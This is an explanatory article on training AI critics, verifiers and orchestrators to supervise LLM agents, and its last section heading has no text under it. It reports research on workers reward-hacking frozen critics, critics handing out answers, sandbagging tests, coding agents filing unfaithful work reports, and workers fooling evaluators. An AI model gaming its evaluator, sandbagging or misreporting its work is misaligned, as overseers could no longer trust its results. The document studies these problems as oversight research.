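A coding agent may work for hours before it has a draft to review, and it may spend most of that time on the wrong idea. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) introduced Caddie, a method that trains a critic to step in while the agent is still working.

Their main test was MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four connected facts. To name the birthplace of a film's director, for example, an agent must first find out who directed the film. In one version of the task, the agent searches 20 supplied passages. In the other, it searches Wikipedia. The worker and the critic both began as Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Training goes as follows:

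1. The frozen worker starts on a question, and a program stops it at a randomly chosen step between the first and the tenth.
2. The critic reads everything the worker has done so far and writes 16 critiques, each containing an analysis and advice on what to do next.
3. The program makes 16 copies of the unfinished task and adds one critique to each.
4. The worker continues every copy until it gives an answer or runs out of room.
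5. Each critique earns 1 if the worker succeeded and 0 if it failed.

The critic then learns from how each critique did relative to the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose four of the 16 critiques lead to a right answer. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so those four each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58. Training then makes critiques like the four more likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, their scores are identical and the program discards the group, so the critic learns from cases where the advice makes a difference.

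Nobody has to label individual steps as right or wrong, which would be difficult because a step that looks like a mistake can be useful. For example, a search that finds nothing can help an agent rule out places to look.

A single continuation is a noisy test of a critique, since a worker can fail after good advice or succeed despite bad advice. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried five continuations per critique, which made training steadier. The final results were similar, so they kept using one.

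After training, the worker decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. The critic reads the record and responds, but the worker cannot ask it a specific question. The table shows success rates for the 4-billion-parameter worker. ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household jobs. Kimi K3 is a much larger model that was not trained as a critic. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a separate Caddie critic for each row.

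| Task | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B as critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, supplied passages | 21.56% | 23.25% | 29.13% | 46.88% |
| MuSiQue, Wikipedia | 10.38% | 16.06% | 19.19% | 21.13% |
| ALFWorld | 23.79% | 20.24% | 30.22% | 49.72% |

With supplied passages, the trained critic more than doubled the worker's success rate. With Wikipedia, the critic also doubled the rate, but from a low base, and its lead over Kimi K3's advice was small enough that it could be due to chance.

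Training the worker directly on the passages task raised its success rate to 49.69%, slightly higher than adding a critic did. But a critic can also help a model that its user cannot retrain. The next table shows results for the critics from the two MuSiQue rows when paired with larger workers they had not been trained with.

| Worker | Supplied passages, alone | With Caddie | Wikipedia, alone | With Caddie |
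|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 41.6% | 19.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 55.9% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 51.0% | 20.1% | 26.3% |

All three gained substantially with supplied passages. With Wikipedia, only Kimi K3 clearly benefited, and the other two gains are too small to count as evidence. Not every second opinion helped, since Kimi K3's success rate on the supplied passages fell to 30.2% when its critic was an untrained copy of itself.

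A critic's skill is partly specific to a particular worker's weaknesses. After Polezhaev and colleagues trained the small worker to a score of 49.69%, the original critic added only two points. A new critic, trained with the improved worker, raised the score to 63.56%. Other researchers retrain the critic as the worker improves.

### When advice hurts, and when it goes too far

Polezhaev and colleagues also tested the MuSiQue critics on tasks they had not been trained on. On customer-service tasks for an online shop, both critics raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 50.3% to between 58% and 60%. On DeepDive, a set of difficult web-research questions, the critic trained on supplied passages lowered the model's score from 48.83% to 44.53%, though with only 64 questions this drop could be due to chance. The critic trained on Wikipedia barely changed the score, which was 49.80%.

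Advice could plausibly do harm here, though. On DeepDive, the small worker tends to stop before it has enough evidence and benefits most from suggestions about what to search for, while the larger worker tends to keep searching after it has found the answer and benefits most from being told to answer. A critic that has learned to tell a small worker to keep searching could easily distract a larger one.

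The timing of advice also matters, sometimes for no apparent reason. Polezhaev and colleagues tested giving the small worker advice at a fixed step, and its success rate rose from 17.75% to 30.88% when they moved the advice from the third step to the fourth.

On mathematics problems, after a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the worker to copy instead of giving advice, for the same reason that teachers rewarded for a student's score give away answers. This is harder on research tasks, though still possible, because the critic cannot search and the facts are usually ones the worker has yet to find. In one DeepDive example, the critic told the worker to return a particular paper title as its final answer. This was good advice because the worker had already found that title, but it also shows that advising can be very close to answering once the critic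 can see the evidence.

The method also takes a lot of resources, because every stopping point requires 16 continuations from exactly the same state. That is easy enough with a fixed set of passages. For the billing bug, the company would have to save the agent's files, running programs and test database, then restore them 16 times. It might be unable to do this if the agent had used an outside payment service.

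### What people do with the work

A developer may merge the billing patch, rewrite half of it, or undo it a week later. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on events like these, using 38,241 real conversations between people and coding agents. They divided the conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a person's request to the agent's report that it has finished. The critic scores each segment and does not write advice, so it works as a verifier.

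They took two outcomes from the record. The first is whether developers merged the pull request, which gives the same label to every segment that contributed to it, including those whose code someone later replaced. The second is code survival:

survival = lines from the segment that remain in the merged change ÷ lines the segment added or modified

If an agent writes 40 lines and 30 remain, survival is 0.75. Only 6% of segments had merge labels, and only 4% had survival labels.

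To make use of segments with no known outcome, Wang and colleagues drew up a rubric of 24 features that are visible in the conversation. Some describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Others describe the person's next message, such as a correction or a demand to undo the change. OpenAI's o3 model labelled every segment for these features without seeing the outcome. The 4-billion-parameter critic learned to predict the features for every segment, and the outcome where one was known. Most of its training labels therefore came from another AI, and it may have learned some of o3's mistakes.

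The first column below shows how well each critic ranked real segments, measured as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The second column shows how often the critic picked a working solution from eight attempts at a benchmark task, on 148 tasks where some attempts worked and some did not.

| Trained on | Ranking real outcomes | Picking a working solution |
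|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.45 (survival), 0.48 (merge) | 45.6% |
| Merge | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge and rubric | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and rubric | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Choosing at random | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Training the critic on which benchmark solutions pass their tests did not help it predict which code developers would keep. It also didn't help on other benchmark tasks, where the critic chose worse than chance. Training on real work did transfer to the benchmark, especially with the rubric.

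The rubric also made the critic more reliable when the worker model changed. A critic trained on survival alone was 7.0 points better than chance at choosing among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 8.1 points worse than chance with Claude Opus 4.5. Adding the rubric put the critic 3.9 points above chance with Sonnet 4.5 and 2.6 points above with Opus 4.5. A company that changes its coding agent every few months would probably prefer the critic trained with the rubric, despite its smaller gain on Sonnet 4.5.

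Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is a better signal than merging, citing scores of 0.69 and 0.58. This isn't settled, because without the rubric the two are almost level. The result also depends on the threshold for success. Survival scores 0.69 when a segment counts as a success only if all its code survived, but 0.54 if half is enough. Code can also survive without being correct. For example, a patch that ignores annual plans can survive as long as nobody on an annual plan complains.

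OpenAI learned something else from real use, which is how much criticism people will put up with. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment. Its successor can read a whole codebase and run the code, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. They judge a possible comment by its expected value to the developer:

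value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves the developer ten minutes on average, while one with a 30% chance wastes six. The reviewer should withhold a comment that unlikely to be correct, even though it would miss some real bugs.

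A checker used only to train a coding model can be much more sensitive than a deployed reviewer, because no developer has to read its false alarms. It can also have extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer has to work out what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate training problems.

Developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. That is useful feedback, but some developers may be making a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken comment, and others may be ignoring a correct one. The figure also doesn't cover bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

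### Faults that are hard to find but easy to confirm

If a supervisor is only as good as the signal it learns from, it is best trained on tasks where a machine can confirm the answer. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the AI research organisation Transluce, argues that supervision includes many such tasks. In his talk *Oversight Foundation Models* (2026), he proposed training "oversight assistants" that study other AI models and report to people.

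Steinhardt argues that a fault can be hard to find but easy to confirm. It may take a very long search to find a request that makes a coding agent slip malicious code into a program, but once someone has found it, anyone can run it and look at the result. A developer can therefore score an assistant's discoveries automatically and train it on an enormous number of them, which is how models improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. With enough of this specialised training, the assistant could become better at supervision than its general ability would suggest. Steinhardt thinks this is necessary because general-purpose models will become superhuman supervisors only when AI in general is superhuman, which he considers too late.

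Transluce has trained an elicitation assistant to search for prompts that bring out a particular behaviour in another model, such as giving harmful advice. A judge model checks whether the response shows the behaviour, and the assistant's reward depends on the result. These searches found models encouraging self-harm, getting angry with users and reinforcing delusions.

An explanation assistant describes what makes a neuron (a small unit inside a model) become active. A second model uses the description to predict when the neuron will be active, and a program scores the description by comparing the prediction with the recorded activity. An assistant built from a model with 8 billion parameters gave better descriptions than GPT-4, which is probably at least ten times larger.

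The explanation assistant is better evidence than the elicitation assistant because its score depends on measurements of the model it describes. The elicitation assistant is scored by another language model, which could be wrong or open to manipulation. But Steinhardt concedes that the explanation assistant can also raise its score by writing descriptions that suit the predicting model. He thinks this probably happens, although the high-scoring descriptions also looked better to people who checked some by hand.

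Both examples are arguably easy cases. Expert programmers can miss a subtle reward hack even when they are looking straight at it. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, is also hard to confirm in safety research that nobody knows how to grade. These are the faults people most need help with, and there may be no easy way to confirm them.

Steinhardt replies that such properties should break down into simpler ones that a machine can check. An assistant that understands each part, and how the parts fit together, could then recognise the whole. That may work for some properties, but how the parts fit together also needs checking, and it may be the hardest thing to check. In the example imagined by Bowkis and colleagues, each of the twenty experiments was sound by itself, and the problem was in how they fit together.

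Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes writing each question about a model as a program that anyone can run. To test for sandbagging, the program generates 20 tasks of a given kind and gives each to the model twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without. A judge model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports sandbagging. The assistant must predict which kinds of task will produce that result, and running the program shows whether it was right. Transluce aims to start with small trials and eventually train on about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each. It has not yet reported results.

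Running the program gives a result, but doesn't establish whether that result measures sandbagging. A model that recognises tests without a label could hold back on both versions of every task, and the gap between them would be zero. The judge might also fail to notice that a piece of safety research was worse than it should have been. Transluce plans to have people rate how well each program captures the question, so the approach still depends on human judgement to decide whether a program measures what it is meant to.

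## How is an AI trained to manage a team of agents?

Given the billing bug, an orchestrator might ask one agent to change the billing code, another to write tests and another to update the help pages. It then reads what they return and decides whether to accept it, ask for it again or make a new plan. Only some of this involves judging anyone's work:

| Step | Scheduling | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
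| Splitting the goal | Deciding what can run at the same time | Stating what a good result would look like |
| Delegating | Choosing a worker, its tools and its budget | – |
| Reading what returns | Noting that the worker has finished | Examining whether the work is right |
| Accepting, redoing or replanning | Retrying after a crash or a missed deadline | Rejecting work because it is poor |

Many orchestrators only schedule work. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes typical software of this kind, which confirms that an agent followed the procedure and declared itself finished, but not that the output is correct. This is fine as long as someone else checks the output. The orchestrator in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) goes further and marks a subtask as resolved only if the workers' reports contain enough evidence.

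### Who is to blame when a team fails?

Suppose a team of one orchestrator, three workers and a checker works on the billing bug. The orchestrator's instructions mention only monthly plans. The worker on the billing code follows them, and the checker approves the final patch. Customers on annual plans are still charged twice, so the reward is 0.

If the team usually succeeds in two attempts out of ten, its average reward is 0.2. The simplest training method gives every decision in the failed attempt the same score, 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the worker that updated the help pages perfectly gets the same score as the orchestrator that forgot about annual plans.

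To find out what went wrong, the company could improve one part at a time and run the job again. With invented numbers:

| Change | Successes in ten attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | – |
| Instructions that mention annual plans | 8 | 6 |
| A better worker on the billing code | 4 | 2 |
| A stricter final check | 5 | 3 |

The delegation caused most of the failures. The gains from the separate improvements add up to 11 successes, even though there were only eight failures, because a stricter check would catch some of the faults that better instructions would prevent. Once the instructions are right, the check might add one success instead of three. A Shapley value accounts for this overlap by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the company could make the improvements, which takes many more runs.

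*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works related to training teams of agents. A reward for the whole team is simple and depends on whether the job succeeded. But this reward becomes less informative as jobs get longer, and an agent that contributes nothing still gets its share. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 subagents through as many as 1,500 steps, and one final score gives very little information about any single step.

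Credit for single decisions is more informative but harder to calculate. If an orchestrator creates an extra worker and the job succeeds, you can't tell from the record whether it would have succeeded anyway. Someone has to run the job without the extra worker or estimate how it would have gone. In Zhang's collection, 23 works attach rewards or credit to individual agents, but only eight do so for the orchestrator's decisions.

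The training method in *COLLATOR* (2026) assigns this kind of credit by changing one choice at a time, such as a worker's role, and comparing the results. The paper reports that this raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points on three tasks and cut the workers' token use by 10% to 32%.

Another option is to reward good management directly, but an orchestrator can exploit that too. Moonshot gave its orchestrator a bonus for running subagents in parallel, because otherwise it might never learn to delegate. With that bonus alone, the orchestrator would have an incentive to create subagents that do nothing useful, so Moonshot added a second bonus for subagents that finish their work. It reduced both bonuses to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the task.

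### E³-Orch: trying the alternatives

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, trained an orchestrator with 7 billion parameters by running the alternatives. They kept the workers frozen. Training goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator reads the task and a list of workers, ranked by ability and price. It proposes a milestone, an intermediate goal that someone could check on its own.
2. It writes a plan for that milestone, which lists the subtasks, the worker for each and which subtasks must wait for others. The rest run in parallel.
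3. A model summarises the workers' results. The orchestrator reads the summary and either sets another milestone or ends the task.
4. After two complete attempts at a task, the program returns to randomly chosen milestones and plans. The orchestrator decides again from the same point, and each alternative runs to the end. This adds up to 16 attempts.
5. The program scores each decision by what followed and adjusts the orchestrator's parameters.

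The alternatives share a history, so a difference in their results is more likely to come from the decision. Caddie's training restarts a worker from one point for the same reason.

Each decision earns three rewards:

- **Performance** depends on how many of the attempts that followed the decision succeeded. It is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one with the same number of attempts and no successes. One success in one attempt earns 0.83 and four in four earn 0.996, whereas a plain average would give both a 1.
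- **Cost** compares the decision with its alternatives: (their average cost − its cost) ÷ the standard deviation of their costs. The program measures cost in tokens, weighted by each worker's price.
- **Completeness** is 1 if the milestone or plan is in the right format and can run, and 0 otherwise. A plan that forgets annual plans can still be complete in this sense.

The program rescales each reward against other decisions of the same kind on that task, then combines them:

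score = performance + 0.1 × cost + 0.1 × completeness

The table shows success rates with 7-billion-parameter workers. MAS-Zero is an orchestrator that needs no training. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and GAIA is a set of real-world questions that require web searches, files and other tools.

| Test | One worker alone | MAS-Zero | Best trained rival | E³-Orch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.0% | 85.1% | 88.1% | 90.4% |
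| ALFWorld (household jobs) | 31.2% | 58.2% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| WebShop | 19.5% | 49.7% | 58.9% | 62.7% |
| GAIA | 3.1% | 11.5% | 17.2% | 20.5% |

E³-Orch beat the strongest competitor on each of the seven tests by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Its performance per token, with tokens weighted by price, was 1.16 to 1.59 times that of the best competing method. It kept its lead when Liu and colleagues replaced the workers with GPT-5-mini, which it had not trained with. However, an untrained orchestrator closed about half or more of the gap between one worker and E³-Orch.

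Branching accounts for a good part of the advantage over other trained orchestrators. When Liu and colleagues used separate attempts instead, average success fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the type of task. It fell by 3.9 to 6.0 points when the orchestrator planned the whole job at the start, without milestones.

### Learning from examples and from workers' requests

E³-Orch chooses workers from a list, whereas the orchestrator in *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) creates a new worker for each subtask by specifying its instructions, background information, tools and underlying model. This orchestrator cannot do any of the work itself and can only delegate or end the task.

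The system performed best when the orchestrator selected the relevant background for each worker. On 50 GAIA questions, it scored 96% with selected background, 86% with none and 84% with all of it.

Ruan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator to imitate about 2,000 records of Gemini 3 Flash doing the job. Its score on GAIA rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, compared with 80% for Gemini in the same role. The average cost of a task rose from $0.36 to $0.68, partly because the orchestrator made more attempts. Imitation avoids the credit problem by treating every recorded decision as correct, so the orchestrator may also learn Gemini's mistakes.

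An AOrchestra worker with the wrong tools has to finish or run out of steps before the orchestrator can help. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets workers pause and ask for a change. The worker describes its progress, says what it needs and includes evidence. The orchestrator can then revise the worker's goal, background information, tools or budget, and the worker continues from where it stopped.

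The workers' feedback also trains the orchestrator. The orchestrator's own model judges whether a reported problem came from an earlier decision, such as giving unclear instructions, or from something else, such as a user changing their mind. If the decision was at fault, the model writes a note about how to improve it. Training then makes the orchestrator's choices more like those it would make if it had the note. This is on-policy distillation, with the orchestrator as its own teacher. The orchestrator also still receives a separate reward for finishing the task.

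Feng and colleagues compared several ways of training a 9-billion-parameter orchestrator. GAIA2 is a test in which circumstances can change during the task.

| System and training | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| AOrchestra, untrained | 63.0% | 29.7% |
| AOrchestra, examples and final reward | 72.7% | 40.0% |
| Workers can ask for changes, untrained | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Workers can ask, examples only | 72.4% | 43.8% |
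| Workers can ask, examples and final reward | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Workers can ask, examples and feedback | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| Workers can ask, all three | 77.9% | 49.2% |

Adding feedback to the final reward raised scores by 1.8 points on GAIA, or about three of its 165 questions, and by 3.1 points on GAIA2. The GAIA2 gain came mostly from tasks with changing requirements or time limits, where requests for help ought to matter. But workers only ask about problems they notice. If a worker confidently fixes only monthly plans, it won't ask for help, so the orchestrator doesn't learn from the mistake.

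### Workers with aims of their own

Workers may also have different goals from the manager. In *M³RL*, Shu and Tian (2018) trained a manager for this situation before language models could do such work. The workers moved around a simple grid, collecting resources or crafting items. The manager could not see each worker's preferences or skills, and some workers accepted jobs they could not do.

The manager watched what the workers did, inferred what they wanted and could do, and offered each a contract with a goal and a bonus. In the resource game, a worker valued its favourite resource at 1 and everything else at 0. To persuade it to collect something else, the manager had to offer a bonus of 2, since a bonus of 1 would only match the favourite. The manager earned 3 for each resource collected under a contract, so it kept 1 after paying the bonus. It earned nothing if the worker accepted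 the contract and never reached the goal. To avoid wasting contracts, it kept a record of how often each worker reached each goal for each bonus.

In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) proposed a much broader "Manager Agent" that would run projects for teams of people and AI systems. They built a simulator with 20 projects, including marketing campaigns and a university accreditation, and had GPT-5 manage them in three ways. Scores run from 0 to 1.

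| Management style | Goals completed | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen at random | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasoning before each action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigning every task at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

GPT-5 completed more goals when it handed out all the work and left the team alone. Masters and colleagues suggest that a manager's interventions can do harm. But GPT-5 respected constraints better when it managed the team actively, especially in projects with many documents and audits. The results varied widely between projects, and newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

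### What a reward for success leaves untrained

E³-Orch's orchestrator sees less than the simulated manager, which could inspect a worker's logs and output. The model that summarises the workers' results is told to leave out tool calls, reasoning and errors unless they affect the answer. On tasks other than mathematics, another model grades the final answer and is told to ignore mistakes in the reasoning. An orchestrator can therefore earn the full performance reward without finding out how its workers got their results.

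E³-Orch sometimes orders a check as a subtask. For a GAIA question about a bishop in a portrait, it had a worker confirm that a record of the bishop's consecration was about the right man. A competing orchestrator also looked for the record in another source and compared the names. Both systems gave the same answer, and Liu and colleagues describe the extra search as redundant. It was redundant for that question, but comparing sources would catch an error if the first source were unreliable. E³-Orch's training rewards checking when it leads to more correct answers and otherwise penalizes it.

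An orchestrator can't safely rely on workers' reports instead of checking their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that unfaithful claims were common in a sample of reports, often alongside real edits and passing tests. Suppose the worker on the billing code reports that it has stopped all double charges and that every test passes. The tests do pass, but none covers annual plans, where customers are still charged twice. If the final score uses the same tests, an orchestrator that accepts the report gets the same performance score as one that reads the patch and has the fault fixed, and a better score on cost.

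Zhang divides an orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a worker, which worker to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Judging whether the returned work is sound would have to be part of combining results, but as of May 2026 Zhang had found no method in which the orchestrator explicitly estimates how uncertain its workers' claims are. Shu and Tian's manager did track which workers completed their tasks, but it could directly observe whether a worker had reached the goal.

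## How does a supervisor's skill grow from working with the agents it oversees?

Suppose the company trains its critic while the coding agent keeps forgetting annual plans. The critic becomes good at spotting this fault, and within a few weeks the agent learns from its comments to handle annual plans correctly. But now the agent charges the wrong amount when a customer changes plans mid-month. The critic saw few faults like this in training, so it approves the patch or tells the agent to check annual plans again.

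The critic is as good as before, but it is out of date. Caddie's critic also became outdated and helped much less once its worker had improved.

### Two ways to go stale

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how a worker's mistakes change during training. They ran copies of a 4-billion-parameter worker from early, middle and late in its training on the same test tasks, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of every failure. In an online shop and a web-search task, the common causes late in training were quite different from the early ones. In simulated household jobs and science experiments, some early mistakes persisted, but the most common ones still changed. Advice that suited the early worker would often have been irrelevant later.

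A worker can also learn to exploit a supervisor that stays the same. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a frozen critic scored a worker's answers during training. The score it gave rose from about 3 to over 80 while the share of correct answers fell from 78% to 0%. Starting with a better critic didn't prevent this. The worker found the critic's weaknesses within a few hundred updates unless the critic also trained on the worker's latest output.

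*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes a milder case, in which the supervisor's weakness was easy to identify. The researchers trained a scorer to tell example answers written by GPT-5.1 from a worker's answers, using eight features such as helpfulness and length. The scorer learned to favor longer answers. When the scorer was frozen, the worker's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and a judge preferred them to the original model's 58.1% of the time. When the researchers kept retraining the scorer on recent answers, length stayed near 648 tokens and the judge preferred the worker's answers 85.8% of the time. But when they removed length from the features, the frozen scorer did almost as well as the updated one (83.7% against 84.6%). So updating a supervisor matters most when it has a flaw that nobody has found and removed.

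### ECHO: training the critic and worker together

Li and colleagues' method, ECHO, updates the critic every time it updates the worker. Both start as copies of the same model. Training goes as follows:

1. The worker attempts a task, and an outside scorer gives the attempt a score from 0 to 1.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, then writes eight separate critiques. Each contains one or two general suggestions.
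3. The worker tries the task again eight times, with a different critique each time, and the scorer grades the new attempts.
4. Each critique earns a reward based on the scores before and after it.
5. The program compares the eight critiques with one another and trains the critic toward the better ones. It does the same for the worker with the eight new attempts.

The critic's reward is:

reward = ln((1.1 − score before) ÷ (1.1 − score after))

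Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic a reward of 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Li and colleagues chose this formula because the last few faults are usually the hardest to find, and a critic rewarded equally for both improvements would have little reason to look for them. Using the plain difference in scores instead lowered performance by about three points in the online shop and four in the science experiments.

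The table shows the 4-billion-parameter worker's scores out of 100.

| Task | Trained without a critic | With a frozen critic | With ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shop) | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| ALFWorld (household jobs) | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| DeepSearch (web search) | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

ECHO did best on every task. On SciWorld, the worker did much worse with a frozen critic than with no critic. The same happened with a 7-billion-parameter worker, which scored 81.24 without a critic and 72.19 with the frozen one. Li and colleagues suspect that the worker followed advice that no longer applied.

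However, the comparison probably overstates the effect of staleness, because the frozen critic appears to have been the original model, which had never trained as a critic. A cleaner test would freeze the critic halfway through its training. The training curves still give some evidence that staleness matters, since in the online shop the frozen critic looked strong early and fell behind later.

The critic's advice also changed as the worker improved. In the online shop, general guidance fell from 62% of critiques early in training to 9% late in training, while comments on a precise error or decision rose from 13% to 42%. Late in training, a second attempt scored 7.54 points higher than the first with a critique and 0.23 points higher without one. Some of that advantage may come from the critic having seen the official score. The method took 11% to 25% more training time than training the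 worker alone.

How often to update the supervisor is a separate choice. *AudioRSI* (2026) warns that a critic that changes at every step may judge the same reasoning inconsistently, which can make the worker's training unstable. Its method replaces the critic with a copy of the current worker at fixed intervals, and only if the worker's answers are at least as accurate as the critic's. Wiliński and colleagues updated their scorer throughout training and saw no instability, so the risk may depend on the method.

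### Criticism that a particular worker can use

A critique can be correct but too difficult for the worker to carry out. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a worker model with 8 billion parameters had to revise a martial-arts story. A critic of the same size suggested a few separate changes, such as adding a former rival and showing how the hero's calligraphy affected the village, and the worker made most of them. A critic with 32 billion parameters suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. A judge rated the larger critic's critique higher (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10), but the worker carried out only isolated parts of it. The worker scored 3.50 for following that critique, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's.

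Kim and colleagues picked that example to illustrate the problem, but they also measured it on 1,000 writing tasks. Replacing a small critic with a larger one raised the rated quality of the criticism in all five comparisons. On average, though, the worker followed the criticism about as well as before, and the final text improved by no more than 0.15 points out of 10. Giving the same critique to a larger worker raised the improvement by 0.31 to 0.56 points. At least in these tests, the worker's ability to use the criticism was more often the limit than the quality of the criticism.

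They therefore trained a critic for one particular worker. A judge model reads the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision together, and considers whether:

- the critique names a real weakness;
- the worker acts on it;
- the aspect it criticised improves;
- the critique and the revision stay faithful to the original task.

The judge then gives one score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. A critic should therefore earn little for a fair point that the worker ignores, or for a vague comment followed by an unrelated improvement. But no rule lowers the score when one condition fails, so this depends on the judge's overall impression.

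The critic writes four critiques of each draft and learns from how their scores compare. The worker then trains to write more like the revisions based on these critiques, but only those judged better than the draft in a separate comparison that leaves out the critique. In the full method, the critic and worker take turns training for three rounds. The next table shows how well the 8-billion-parameter worker then performed without a critic. The right-hand column gives the share of expected points that its research reports covered.

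| Critic used to train the worker | WritingBench score | Key points covered |
|---|---|---|
| None (original worker) | 72.33 | 71.93% |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 75.41 | 73.46% |
| Rewarded only for a better revision | 75.63 | 74.37% |
| Rewarded only for the quality of its critique | 75.18 | 74.19% |
| Rewarded for useful advice to this worker | 75.96 | 75.21% |
| The same, updated as the worker improves | 76.72 | 76.14% |

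Most of the improvement came from training on revisions at all. The differences between critics are small, but human readers noticed them. In a blind comparison on 50 writing tasks, a majority of three students preferred the worker trained with an updated critic on 36 tasks and the one trained with a fixed critic on five.

A further test shows that the content of the criticism matters. Before the worker was trained, asking it to revise its drafts without a critique raised its score by 0.97 points, while the trained critic's comments raised it by 2.78. When Kim and colleagues shuffled those comments so that each draft received advice meant for another, the score rose by only 0.55, less than it did without a critique.

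Critics also did best with the worker they had trained for. A critic tailored to the 8-billion-parameter worker raised that worker's final score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for one tailored to a 4-billion-parameter relative and 2.29 for one tailored to a smaller model from another family. The untrained critic with 120 billion parameters raised it by 3.08, so a large general critic was better than a small one trained for a different worker. A company that often changes its coding agent might do better with the large critic, unless it can afford to retrain the small one each time.

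### Oversight leagues: keeping the supervisor ahead

In both methods the critic adapts to the worker, but nothing ensures that it stays ahead. A proposal for "oversight leagues" is meant to keep it ahead. The proposal assumes that a capable enough worker can fool any fixed evaluator, and that people cannot improve quickly enough to evaluate the worker themselves. The worker and an AI evaluator therefore train as opponents, with the worker looking for behaviour that the evaluator wrongly approves of and the evaluator learning to catch it.

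Each side practises against the other's current version and a mixture of its past versions. Past versions matter because an evaluator that trains only on the latest tricks may forget the old ones. The idea comes from AlphaStar, a program that learned the video game StarCraft by playing a league of opponents.

The evaluator then gets several kinds of practice that the worker does not:

- **Future opponents.** The program simulates several rounds of training in advance, so that the evaluator can avoid changes that the worker would quickly learn to get around.
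- **Misleading inputs.** The evaluator trains on examples with tiny alterations chosen to cause the largest possible error.
- **Its own false ideals.** The program searches for whatever the evaluator would rate most highly, however absurd, and then teaches the evaluator that this is a bad example.

The evaluator's lead over the worker has to be small, because a worker that always loses learns nothing. But the lead must never disappear, because a worker that gets ahead even briefly might use the opportunity to stay ahead. The proposal includes no way to measure the lead during training. It also assumes that one side is simply ahead of the other, although an evaluator could be better at finding faulty code and worse at noticing a misleading explanation.

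Nobody appears to have tested the whole scheme, but researchers have tried parts of it. The system in *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) develops strategies for competitive games and adds every new champion to the evaluator's pool of opponents, so later strategies must also beat all the earlier champions. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests reward models hardened against misleading inputs. Workers trained with these models strayed less from their original behaviour, and an AI judge preferred their answers. This is encouraging, but the reward models were hardened only once, before the workers' training began, so the result doesn't show that an evaluator could stay ahead of a worker that keeps improving.

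### Can a smaller critic keep up?

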